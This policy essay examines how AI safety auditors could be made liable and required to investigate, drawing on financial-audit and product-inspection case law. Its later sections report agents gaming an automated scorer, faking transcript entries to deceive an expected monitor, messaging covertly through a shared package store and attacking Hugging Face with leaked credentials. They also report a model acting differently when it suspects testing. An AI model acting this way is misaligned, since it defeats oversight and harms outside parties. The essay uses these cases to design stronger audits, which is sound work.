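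A statute can also give the public a right to sue. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued securities can sue an accountant who certified false figures in the offering documents. They need not have hired the accountant or, in most cases, read the figures. The accountant avoids liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the figures. This comes close to a duty to investigate, because an accountant that did not investigate cannot use this defence.

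Courts seldom infer a right to sue that the legislature left out. In *Touche Ross & Co. v. Redington* (1979), a brokerage had collapsed after its auditor certified reports that federal law required the brokerage to file. The Supreme Court held that the law required the reports but gave nobody a right to sue over them. A federal court would probably reach the same conclusion about an AI statute that merely requires auditors to be competent, as Illinois's does. Illinois's attorney general could not penalize auditors under the Act either, since its penalties apply to developers.

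### A condition of a licence

A licensing body can examine an auditor's files and penalize the auditor for poor work, even if the work harmed no one. The auditor risks a fine, a suspension or the loss of its whole business. California's register and the FRONTIER bill's licence for IVOs both work this way, but only the bill gives the auditor much in return.

A licence can also give auditors powers. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in American fields from nursing homes to organic food. They found that every system gave auditors some access to otherwise confidential information, which outsiders examining AI products usually lack. They class both access and legal immunity as privileges that help auditors work and protect them from retaliation. A legislature could grant these privileges only to auditors that accept public duties, so that an auditor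 that contracted out of the duties would lose the access.

The weak point is the licensor, which needs staff who can recognise a bad audit and must be willing to impose a sanction that may remove one of the few firms able to do the work.

### Why outsiders can rarely sue an auditor

The third route lets the people who were hurt enforce the auditor's duty themselves. American and English courts have allowed this only in fairly limited circumstances, and their reasons matter for AI.

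In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million. The company was actually insolvent. One of Stern's employees had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger during the audit, and a junior accountant added them to the total without checking. The auditors supplied 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors. A lender called Ultramares relied on one and lost its money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

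In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) held for New York's highest court that a lender could not recover from auditors for negligence, even though the evidence supported a finding of it. If a "thoughtless slip or blunder" were enough, he wrote, auditors might face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" (quoted in Casebriefs, *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche, Niven & Co*). The decision denied outsiders a duty of care, but it held that auditors owed everyone to whom the client might show the certificate a duty to make it honestly, and it ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

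American states have since adopted different rules on which outsiders can sue an auditor. Many let a lender sue if the auditor knew that its report was meant for a limited group that included the lender. California's rule is fairly strict. Its Supreme Court held in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992) that only the client can sue for ordinary negligence in an audit, although outsiders whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over a negligent misstatement.

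In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the English courts asked what the audit was for. Caparo had bought shares in the electrical manufacturer Fidelity after its 1984 accounts came out, and then taken over the company. It claimed that the accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000, and that the auditors, Touche Ross, had been negligent. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, assumed these claims were true and ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care.

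Lord Bridge said a claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable, that the parties were in a close enough relationship ("proximity"), and that it is fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. He conceded that the last two requirements are little more than labels. Parliament's purpose in requiring audits decided the case. That purpose was to let shareholders as a body hold directors to account at the general meeting, and it did not include helping anyone, even an existing shareholder, decide whether to buy shares.

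If the purpose of a compulsory audit determines whom the auditor must protect, a legislature drafting an AI law can state that the audit exists to protect people whom the model might injure. That statement would give an English court a reason to find a duty that it could not find for Caparo. An American court might well reason the same way.

### Victims of an AI accident

Suppose Northgate's agent escapes again after a clean report from Calder and attacks a regional hospital network. Some patients die, the attack ruins equipment, and businesses across the region lose income. The businesses, most of which will never have heard of Calder, would have the hardest case against it, because their loss is purely financial and they are the indeterminate class that Cardozo feared.

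The patients' families have a better claim. Lord Bridge stressed in the House of Lords that a duty to avoid injuring people or damaging their property is quite different from a duty to avoid causing them financial loss. *Ultramares* and *Caparo* were both about financial loss, so neither rules out a claim for injury or death. But the auditor's failure would be in not stopping someone else from causing the harm, and courts have struggled with such claims.

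An English shipping case shows how far this reluctance can go. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying cargo to Italy, developed cracks in her hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a nonprofit that inspects and classifies ships, recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected because that meant unloading and dry-docking the ship, and the surveyor instead approved her to sail after temporary repairs. The repairs cracked the next day, and within a week she sank with the cargo.

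The House of Lords in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995) assumed that NKK's surveyor had been negligent but held, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn's reasons would help an AI evaluator defend a similar claim. He reasoned that the shipowner was primarily responsible for the ship and the inspector's role was secondary. NKK worked for the collective welfare and did a job that states would otherwise have to do. If cargo owners could sue, inspectors would become defensive and might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. Claims would also upset a settled system in which cargo owners insured their goods and could already claim a limited sum from the shipowner.

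Lord Lloyd dissented. He thought the relationship was very close, because the surveyor knew that the cargo was on board and would go down with the ship. He added that there was no evidence about the cost of insurance and that predictions about it were guesswork. I find his reasoning more persuasive for AI, where the potential victims have no contract with the developer and no international insurance system built around the risk. English law has also treated claims for bodily injury more generously. Three years after *Marc Rich*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector and the body that certified an experimental aircraft owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed.

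The nearest American parallel is a food-safety audit. In 2011 the auditor Primus Labs rated Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, "superior" a few weeks before its melons caused a listeria outbreak. At least 147 people fell ill and 33 died, according to official figures in barfblog's *Judge denies dismissal in PrimusLabs cantaloupe cases*. The article also reported 66 victims' cases in more than a dozen states. Primus asked the courts to dismiss the claims, arguing that the harm was beyond its control.

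Courts disagreed about whether the victims' claims against the auditor, Primus, could proceed. Iowa State University's *Underwood v. Jensen Farms* reports that a federal court in Oklahoma ruled that the auditor owed the victim no duty. In *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana let a wrongful-death claim proceed. A Colorado judge also let dozens of cases go forward, writing that the auditor should have recognised that the audit "was necessary to protect the public", according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Judge Orders Cantaloupe Listeria Cases Against Primus Labs Move Forward*. In *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe*, Marler, one of the victims' lawyers, counted nine courts in their favour and three against. These were early rulings that took the victims' allegations as true and did not decide whether Primus was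 liable.

FDA Law Blog's *FSMA and Auditor Liability* summarises one court's reasons for dismissing a claim, which suggest what a statute should address. The auditor, Primus, had given its report only to Jensen, and nobody showed that the victim relied on it. No contract or regulation required the audit, and nothing in the claim established what the audit was meant to achieve. A compulsory AI audit with a stated public purpose and a published summary would remove most of these objections, but an audit under the voluntary White House accord would remove few of them.

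To prove causation, families would still have to show that a careful auditor would have found the weakness and that Northgate or the government would then have acted in time. That could be impossible if Calder had no right to see the tickets. Under the FRONTIER bill, the argument would rarely get that far, because the bill's near-immunity for IVOs blocks all negligence claims.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

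American lawmakers who give auditors stronger powers must respect limits on what private bodies may do for the government. Courts have applied these limits to private bodies that make binding decisions and to those that carry out searches.

#### Private bodies with government power

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry fix wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which local boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the second scheme because the private boards answered to a public body with the final say. It applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company helped calculate the fees that fund telephone and internet subsidies,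 but the Federal Communications Commission decided the rate.

Enforcement is less settled than rule-making. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Congress could not let a private horse-racing authority investigate and punish rule-breakers with so little supervision by the Federal Trade Commission. Two other appeals courts had upheld the same law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration.

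The FRONTIER bill stays on the safer side of this line because the Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for an IVO's judgement and only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. A law would be much more open to legal challenge if it let an IVO block a model's release with no appeal to an official, or if it let IVOs write the standards that bind developers. State laws face somewhat different rules because each state's constitution governs what its legislature may delegate, but the federal guarantee of due process also applies to them.

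Supervising the auditors raises a related problem. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. The statute describes the PCAOB as a private nonprofit, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers because of the power they held. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove them, and only for good cause. The President could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held, five to four, that this double layer of protection left the President with too little control.

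The Court struck out only the members' protection from dismissal, and the Board carried on. A new federal overseer for AI auditors could likewise be private in form if a proper official appointed its members and could dismiss them. The FRONTIER bill avoids the question by giving the job to an Under Secretary in an ordinary government department.

#### Searches on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and normally does not restrict private parties. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), however, the Supreme Court applied it to tests carried out by private railways. Federal rules authorised, but did not require, the railways to give crew members breath and urine tests after certain accidents and safety violations. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had overridden conflicting contracts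 and state laws, made clear that it favoured testing and claimed a right to the results. It then upheld the tests, even without warrants, because railway safety justified them.

An IVO under the FRONTIER bill looks rather similar. The bill would require Northgate to open its systems to Calder, which would send its findings to the government. Calder might well count as the government's agent when it searches the ticketing system. If so, the search could still be lawful, but it would have to be reasonable.

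*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that a law requiring businesses to show their records on demand must let them object to a neutral decision-maker before they are punished for refusing. A city ordinance made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The US Supreme Court struck this down by five to four because hoteliers had no chance to object first. It also refused to treat hotels as a "closely regulated" industry, for which the rules are looser. The Court had recognised only four such industries, including mining and the sale of firearms, so the drafters of an AI law should not count on the AI industry becoming the fifth.

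A statute can meet the requirement easily by letting a developer contest a demand before a judge or an independent official, with no penalty until the decision. Because the developer could delete logs in the meantime, an AI law could impose an immediate freeze on deleting records. The *Patel* majority addressed the same risk by allowing an officer who suspected tampering to guard the register until the hearing. Unannounced inspections, which AAL-4 would involve, need more care, perhaps with a warrant procedure or a narrow exception for emergencies. An auditor that sees only what the developer freely agrees to show avoids the Fourth Amendment but will miss whatever the developer prefers to hide.

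### Does supervision change auditors?

The PCAOB offers the best evidence on the licence route. Its inspectors make yearly visits to firms with more than 100 listed clients and visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They select individual audits, read the files and question the staff.

Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked alike on these measures before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused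 the change. This is good evidence but not proof, because countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways.

Daniel Aobdia (2018) studied the PCAOB's confidential records of individual inspections. He found that after inspectors criticised an engagement, auditors put more effort into it and into other audits by the same office or partner.

Firms care enough about inspections to cheat on them. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges. Some of the charges concerned lists of audits due for inspection, which former PCAOB staff had leaked and KPMG personnel had used to go back and improve the files. An AI regulator that announced which audits it planned to check would invite the same behaviour.

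Financial auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards, but two decades of inspections have hardly made auditors reliable. Inspectors concluded that the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

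The PCAOB's position has also weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the Board survived. The SEC has since replaced most of the Board's members and cut its 2026 budget by about 9%. Even if a legislature imposes a strict duty on auditors, a later one can leave that duty in law but underfund the body that enforces it.

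### EY and Wirecard

The Wirecard case in Germany shows what an auditor may lose after a very large failure. In June 2020 the payments company admitted that €1.9 billion of cash in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and repeatedly approved its accounts.

In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies and other public-interest businesses as new audit clients. The regulator also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. EY kept its licence and existing clients. Investors and Wirecard's insolvency administrator sued EY for far larger sums, and those claims were still before the courts in 2025.

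The ban probably hurt more than the fine, which was tiny compared with the missing money. But the ban came nearly three years after the collapse, even though the failure was about as easy to detect as an audit failure can be, since someone only had to ask the banks whether they held the cash.

### When nothing goes wrong

AI auditors will seldom be tested as clearly as financial auditors are. A financial auditor's mistakes come to light when a client goes bankrupt, corrects its accounts or attracts investors who profit from exposing fraud. A frontier model may never cause a catastrophe even if several auditors have been careless, so a clean record is very weak evidence that they did their work well.

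To take invented figures, suppose a lax audit saves the auditor $500,000 a year but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would expose it. If the auditor's total assets are $20 million, it can lose no more than that, however many billions the disaster costs. Its expected loss from the lax audit is therefore 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year, which is less than it saves. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem, and raising damages does not solve it once they exceed what the defendant owns.

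Checks on the auditor's work change its incentives much more. If a regulator repeated one in five audits each year, chosen at random, and could recognise a lax one, a lax auditor's chance of going undetected for ten years would fall to about 11%. Researchers arranged repeat tests of this kind for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. After a near miss, such as an AI agent escaping, the regulator could also check whether the last audit had examined the controls that failed.

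The law has to bind AI auditors to the public mainly through licensing, because a licensing body can punish a bad audit even if no incident follows. Lawsuits still matter, mostly to deter dishonest auditors and to compensate victims who would otherwise get nothing.

### Would liability drive auditors away?

Lord Steyn feared that inspectors would avoid the most dangerous ships. His concern applies strongly to AI evaluation, where small nonprofits might decline to examine the riskiest models. Developers would then have fewer auditors to choose from, and the remaining auditors might be those with the least to lose.

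Some evidence suggests that heavier regulation pushes auditors out. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Congress created the PCAOB. On average, these firms were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by peer reviews and inspections, and their former clients got tougher audits afterwards. Much of this exit was therefore good for financial audit. But AI evaluation has far fewer firms, and if two or three good ones left, there could be nobody able to test for a particular danger.

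Lawmakers can cap an auditor's liability. Germany has long capped what a negligent auditor must pay its client. At the time of the Wirecard scandal, the cap for a listed company was €4 million per audit. In 2021, Germany raised it to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence at listed companies. British law lets a company and its auditor agree on a limit, subject to shareholders' approval, but a court can raise it if it is unfairly low. Both approaches mainly concern what the auditor owes its client, so neither transfers neatly to AI, where the important cap is the one on claims by third parties.

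Compulsory insurance would provide money to compensate those strangers. In the example above, $200 million of cover would raise the expected cost of a lax audit from $200,000 to $2 million a year. The insurer would bear that cost, so a lax auditor would pay more only if the insurer could tell it from a careful one and charge it a higher premium. Insurers normally judge this from past claims, but there are almost none against AI safety auditors. Insurers might instead rely on the regulator's inspections, refuse cover, or exclude the catastrophes for which the public most needs it.

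A safe harbour protects auditors from liability if they meet certain conditions. The FRONTIER bill's near-immunity for IVOs is a very generous version. A better version would borrow from section 11 of the Securities Act and let an auditor escape liability by proving that it had made a reasonable investigation, including a search for problems the developer had not disclosed, and had recorded what it was not allowed to see. This defence would give Calder a reason to ask for tickets 42 and 43 and to write down the answer. A cap on liability, set at the level of the available insurance, would keep good auditors in the market.

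## A duty to look for problems

For several years before the Kingston Cotton Mill Company failed in the 1890s, its manager inflated its profits by overstating its stock of cotton and yarn. The auditors copied his figures into the balance sheet because he had certified them. If they had added the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracted the sales, they would have seen that the closing figure needed explaining. The English Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled in 1896 that they had done their duty. Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor is "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound" and may trust a company's established employees if nothing looks wrong.

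In a less famous part of his judgment, he says that an auditor who finds something suspicious should "probe it to the bottom". Under that test, Calder would have to pursue tickets 42 and 43, because the missing numbers, the gap in the logs and the engineer's slip are plainly suspicious together. But Northgate could have kept this duty from arising by giving Calder an incident summary without ticket numbers. If the duty to search begins only with suspicion, a developer benefits from leaving clues out of the records it provides, and an auditor that would rather not find problems can avoid looking where it might find them.

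### Compulsory checks in financial audit

Accountants later dealt with this weakness by making certain checks compulsory. In 1938 it emerged that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million of assets that did not exist, including stock in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. From 1939 the American profession expected auditors to attend stocktaking and ask the client's customers to confirm what they owed, even if the auditors trusted the client.

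The main international standard on fraud, ISA 240, takes the same approach. Whether or not they suspect anybody, auditors must test accounting entries, look for bias in management's estimates and normally presume a risk of fraud in reported revenue. They must also maintain "professional scepticism", which means having a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. The revised version, issued in 2025 for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit and gives more detailed steps for following them up. The duty is still to find large errors in the accounts, so auditors don't have to discover that a chemical company is poisoning a river unless the poisoning could materially distort the figures.

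American rules make a similar distinction for breaches of the law. Auditors must look for breaches that directly affect the accounts, such as tax violations. According to Mondaq's *US Audit Board Rightly Paused New Plan for Illegal Act Reporting*, which opposed changing the rule, they need not address breaches of other laws unless "specific information" about a possible breach with a material effect comes to their attention. Even then, they may rely mainly on management to judge the likelihood that a breach occurred.

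### The PCAOB's 2023 proposal

In June of that year the PCAOB (2023) proposed to strengthen auditors' duties to identify, evaluate and communicate breaches of the law. According to Wolters Kluwer's *PCAOB issues proposal to increase auditor vigilance against fraud and other noncompliance* (2023), auditors would have had to "proactively identify" the laws that applied to a company and whose breach could materially affect its accounts. They would have done this by questioning people at the company and using other procedures, without waiting for a sign of trouble.

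Two of the Board's five members, Duane DesParte and Christina Ho, voted against the proposal. DesParte feared that auditors would have to look for signs of any breach of any law, however small, anywhere in the company (Gibson Dunn, *Another Step in Seeking to Broaden the Scope of Public Company Audits*). According to a dissenting statement on the PCAOB's website, auditors are accountants and "not legal experts", so they would have to hire lawyers and raise their fees, and the proposal made no allowance for smaller audit firms. Members of company audit committees made similar points in a letter published by the Center for Audit Quality (2023). They also complained that the proposal took too little account of the compliance officers and lawyers who already do this work inside companies.

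The proposal attracted nearly 200 different comment letters (Dunshee, *PCAOB’s “NOCLAR” Proposal*, 2024). The Board held a roundtable in March 2024 but shelved the plan that November, two weeks after Donald Trump's election (Soyoung Ho, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*, 2024). In May 2026 the Board's new leaders dropped nearly all of their predecessors' unfinished projects (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026). A month later they asked the public whether to reopen the NOCLAR proposal.

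They have reopened it in a milder form. By November 2026, PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed a project to modernise the old standard through a "scalable, risk-based approach", and staff were still working out a plan for it. One of the new members, Steven Laughton, had cited the 2023 proposal when he argued for "hitting singles and doubles" rather than home runs, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities*.

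The strongest argument against the PCAOB's proposal was that it was too broad. A listed company must obey tax, employment, environmental and many other laws, and an accountant has no special skill in most of them. An AI safety auditor would have the much narrower task of looking for facts that bear on catastrophic risk, and should already have the relevant skills. The cost argument is also weaker for AI, because the PCAOB's rule would have applied to thousands of companies and an AI law would apply to perhaps a dozen. But the proposal's history shows the risk of leaving an agency to write the duty to search, because new officials can drop a draft rule within months.

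### The breast-implant cases

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. EU law required PIP to have its quality system checked by a notified body, a private organisation that a member state authorises to certify products before sale. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this.

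TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 16 February 2017 in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not using approved silicone.

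The German courts asked the EU's highest court what a notified body had to do. The Court answered that the 1993 directive on medical devices allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices and examine business records, but put them under no general obligation to do so. However, if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the directive, the notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its duties. Those duties included checking that the manufacturer kept to its approved quality system and suspending, restricting or withdrawing the certificate if need be. The Court reasoned that they would be a "dead letter" if a notified body could ignore such evidence.

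The Court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect the people who use the devices. A German appeal court had denied this when it rejected Schmitt's claim. But the Court left national law to determine when patients could sue, provided the rules were no less favourable to such claims than to similar domestic ones and did not make them practically impossible to bring.

Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) called the duty to act on evidence "somewhat circular". The evidence against PIP was in its invoices, and TÜV did not have to read them unless it already had other evidence against PIP.

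National courts then reached different results. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower court had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients for breaching its duties, and it sent the case back for TÜV's conduct to be re-examined. In France, the Cour de cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women. These courts were judging the same inspections, so a law that makes auditors investigate "on evidence" should give examples of what counts as evidence.

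Legislators did more than the courts to change inspections. In 2013 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that notified bodies make unannounced visits, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that *Schmitt* left people in the industry unsure whether the visits were required. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and began to apply in 2021, required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced, at random, at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. They also had to keep their plan for these visits secret from the manufacturer.

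### What an investigation of an AI developer would involve

The AI equivalents of PIP's invoices are mostly logs. Developers use agents internally to write code, run experiments and test other models, and they can record every command an agent issues. An auditor with these logs could look for cases where agents accessed systems without permission, and check whether the company's incident reports mention them. Training records could show whether the same behaviour had appeared earlier and whether engineers noticed it.

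METR has set out what an outsider needs to investigate an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigator should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use automated classifiers to find similar events in the training data. A more thorough investigation would retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

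Interviews work best if the auditor picks the people and the company's lawyer stays out of the room. Employees also need a way to contact the auditor themselves. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 study of workplace fraud, tips uncovered 43% of cases and external audits only 3%. Those frauds were mostly thefts from employers, so the figures may not carry over to AI safety, but a short tip from an engineer could save an auditor weeks of searching.

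An unannounced test shows how a safeguard normally works. A developer that knows the date of a test can tighten its filters beforehand and loosen them afterwards. The auditor could test the public product through ordinary customer accounts without the developer's knowledge. For models that only employees can use, the auditor would need standing access or a right to arrive without warning.

Unlike PIP's implants, a model can behave differently when its input looks like a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often stated in its output that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often. An auditor with access to a model's internals can run a similar check. It can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of real work, or disguise a test as a real task.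 An auditor with only black-box access can only disguise tests, and cannot do that very well.

A developer can block much of this work by limiting auditors' access, which Illinois's audit law partly allows. Even the FRONTIER bill would not give licensed auditors the right to arrive unannounced.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The closest real example is the investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

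OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 10 July one agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face that it had found on the internet, and the next day hundreds of agents were uploading malicious files to Hugging Face's servers.

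About 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores for tasks they hadn't done. OpenAI had never switched on a check that had the scorer read the agents' transcripts, but the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they expected one, so some developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The fakes it found were all small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better ones. An auditor therefore can't rely on an agent's log without checking it against something the agent could not alter.

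OpenAI invited METR and agreed with it on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover. The original plan was two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a much simpler search for agents that used the message board. METR estimates that it ended up with slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

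This was generous for voluntary access, and the later visits considerably improved the report. But METR could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems itself. The scope also excluded several of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or its planned fixes would. OpenAI researchers told METR that models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents kept compromising its own systems after 13 July, the last day in scope. An auditor with a duty to investigate would have had to follow both leads, but METR had agreed not to.

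Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often described other agents' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that concern about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its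 findings, and its candour about this pressure is a good reason to believe them, but a less scrupulous auditor would feel the same pressure and not disclose it.

### A draft duty

A legislature could write a workable duty to investigate in a few lines:

> An auditor must take reasonable care to discover facts that the developer has not disclosed and that would materially change an assessment of catastrophic risk from its models. For this purpose the auditor must:
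>
> (a) every year, examine records, systems and staff of the auditor's choosing;
>
> (b) promptly investigate any information that would lead a competent auditor to suspect such a fact; and
>
> (c) at least once a year, carry out an unannounced inspection or test.

Like stocktaking in a financial audit, the yearly search in (a) is required even if the auditor trusts the developer completely. The auditor must also choose the sample itself, since OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left gaps even though OpenAI was trying to help. A regulator should publish a minimum list of checks, such as comparing incident reports with network logs, and update it as models change. A court could also judge the auditor's work against this list.

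Paragraph (b) restates the second half of *Kingston Cotton Mill*. The law should list examples of suspicious information to avoid the disagreement that followed *Schmitt*. These should include a gap in numbered records, an unexplained pause in logging, an employee's tip, a refusal of access, and a test result that contradicts the developer's own. A serious incident should always count as suspicious information. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose reviews after incidents and major releases, between deeper periodic assessments, because changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days.

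The unannounced check in (c) makes it riskier for a company to hide problems before the yearly search. The auditor could do the check remotely, by demanding that morning's logs from a computer cluster it had picked at random or by testing the public product through customer accounts. In-person visits would need the legal safeguards that American courts require for searches on the government's behalf.

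Reasonable care means the care that a competent AI safety auditor would have taken with the access the law provides and the information available at the time. The auditor would not guarantee that it had found everything. This standard is fairer than the FRONTIER bill's rule on licences, which an auditor can break by missing a well-hidden danger despite careful work. In return, the auditor should have to record what it searched, which leads it dropped and why. If the developer refuses access, the auditor must record that too, and a regulator or court should be able to order the developer to comply.

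Under this duty, Calder would have to open tickets 42 and 43, interview the engineer without the company lawyer, and use network records to find out what happened during the two days missing from the logs. If the tickets were duplicates that somebody had deleted within the hour, and the network records showed nothing unusual, Calder could note this and stop. But if Northgate said it had lost the network records too, Calder would have a stronger reason to continue.

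### Cost, competence and false reassurance

A real search is expensive, but the developers can afford it. METR's free computing alone was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire audit at the lowest assurance level. The FRONTIER bill's heavier audit covers only companies that spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, and an investigation costing $5 million a year would be 0.15% of that minimum. The burden would be larger for a company just above Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million, so the regulator could reasonably set a shorter list of checks for such companies.

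The field of AI evaluation is small, and few evaluators have experience of interviewing reluctant witnesses or reconstructing deleted files. An auditor could hire forensic accountants and computer security investigators for this work, much as financial auditors bring in specialists to value property, but there would still be a shortage of people who understand the models. If a law imposed the full duty on every auditor at once, some would have to certify searches they weren't capable of doing, so it makes sense to apply the duty first to audits of the few largest developers.

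A duty to search could also make a clean report seem more reliable than it is. In a hypothetical month, a developer runs 1,000 long agent sessions, and an agent breaks out of its test environment in three of them. An auditor that read 100 sessions at random would have about a 73% chance of missing all three, and would have to read about 630 to reduce that chance to 5%. An auditor therefore needs software to search every session for warning signs and people to read the sessions it flags. METR's experience shows how far to trust such software.

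The duty should be judged against what readers believe now. Many people assume that an auditor looks for hidden dangers, but most current contracts don't require this. A report would correct some of this misunderstanding if it described what the auditor searched, what it could not see and how it might have missed a danger. METR described these things at length, although a press release is likely to leave them out.

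### Should the state do the most critical checks?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, doubt that private auditors should do all of this work. They compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, and found that public bodies are more involved where the information is sensitive, checking is costly, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

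The most critical AI tests meet all four conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public oversight, could audit security and company governance and run black-box tests. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to do the public share of this work.

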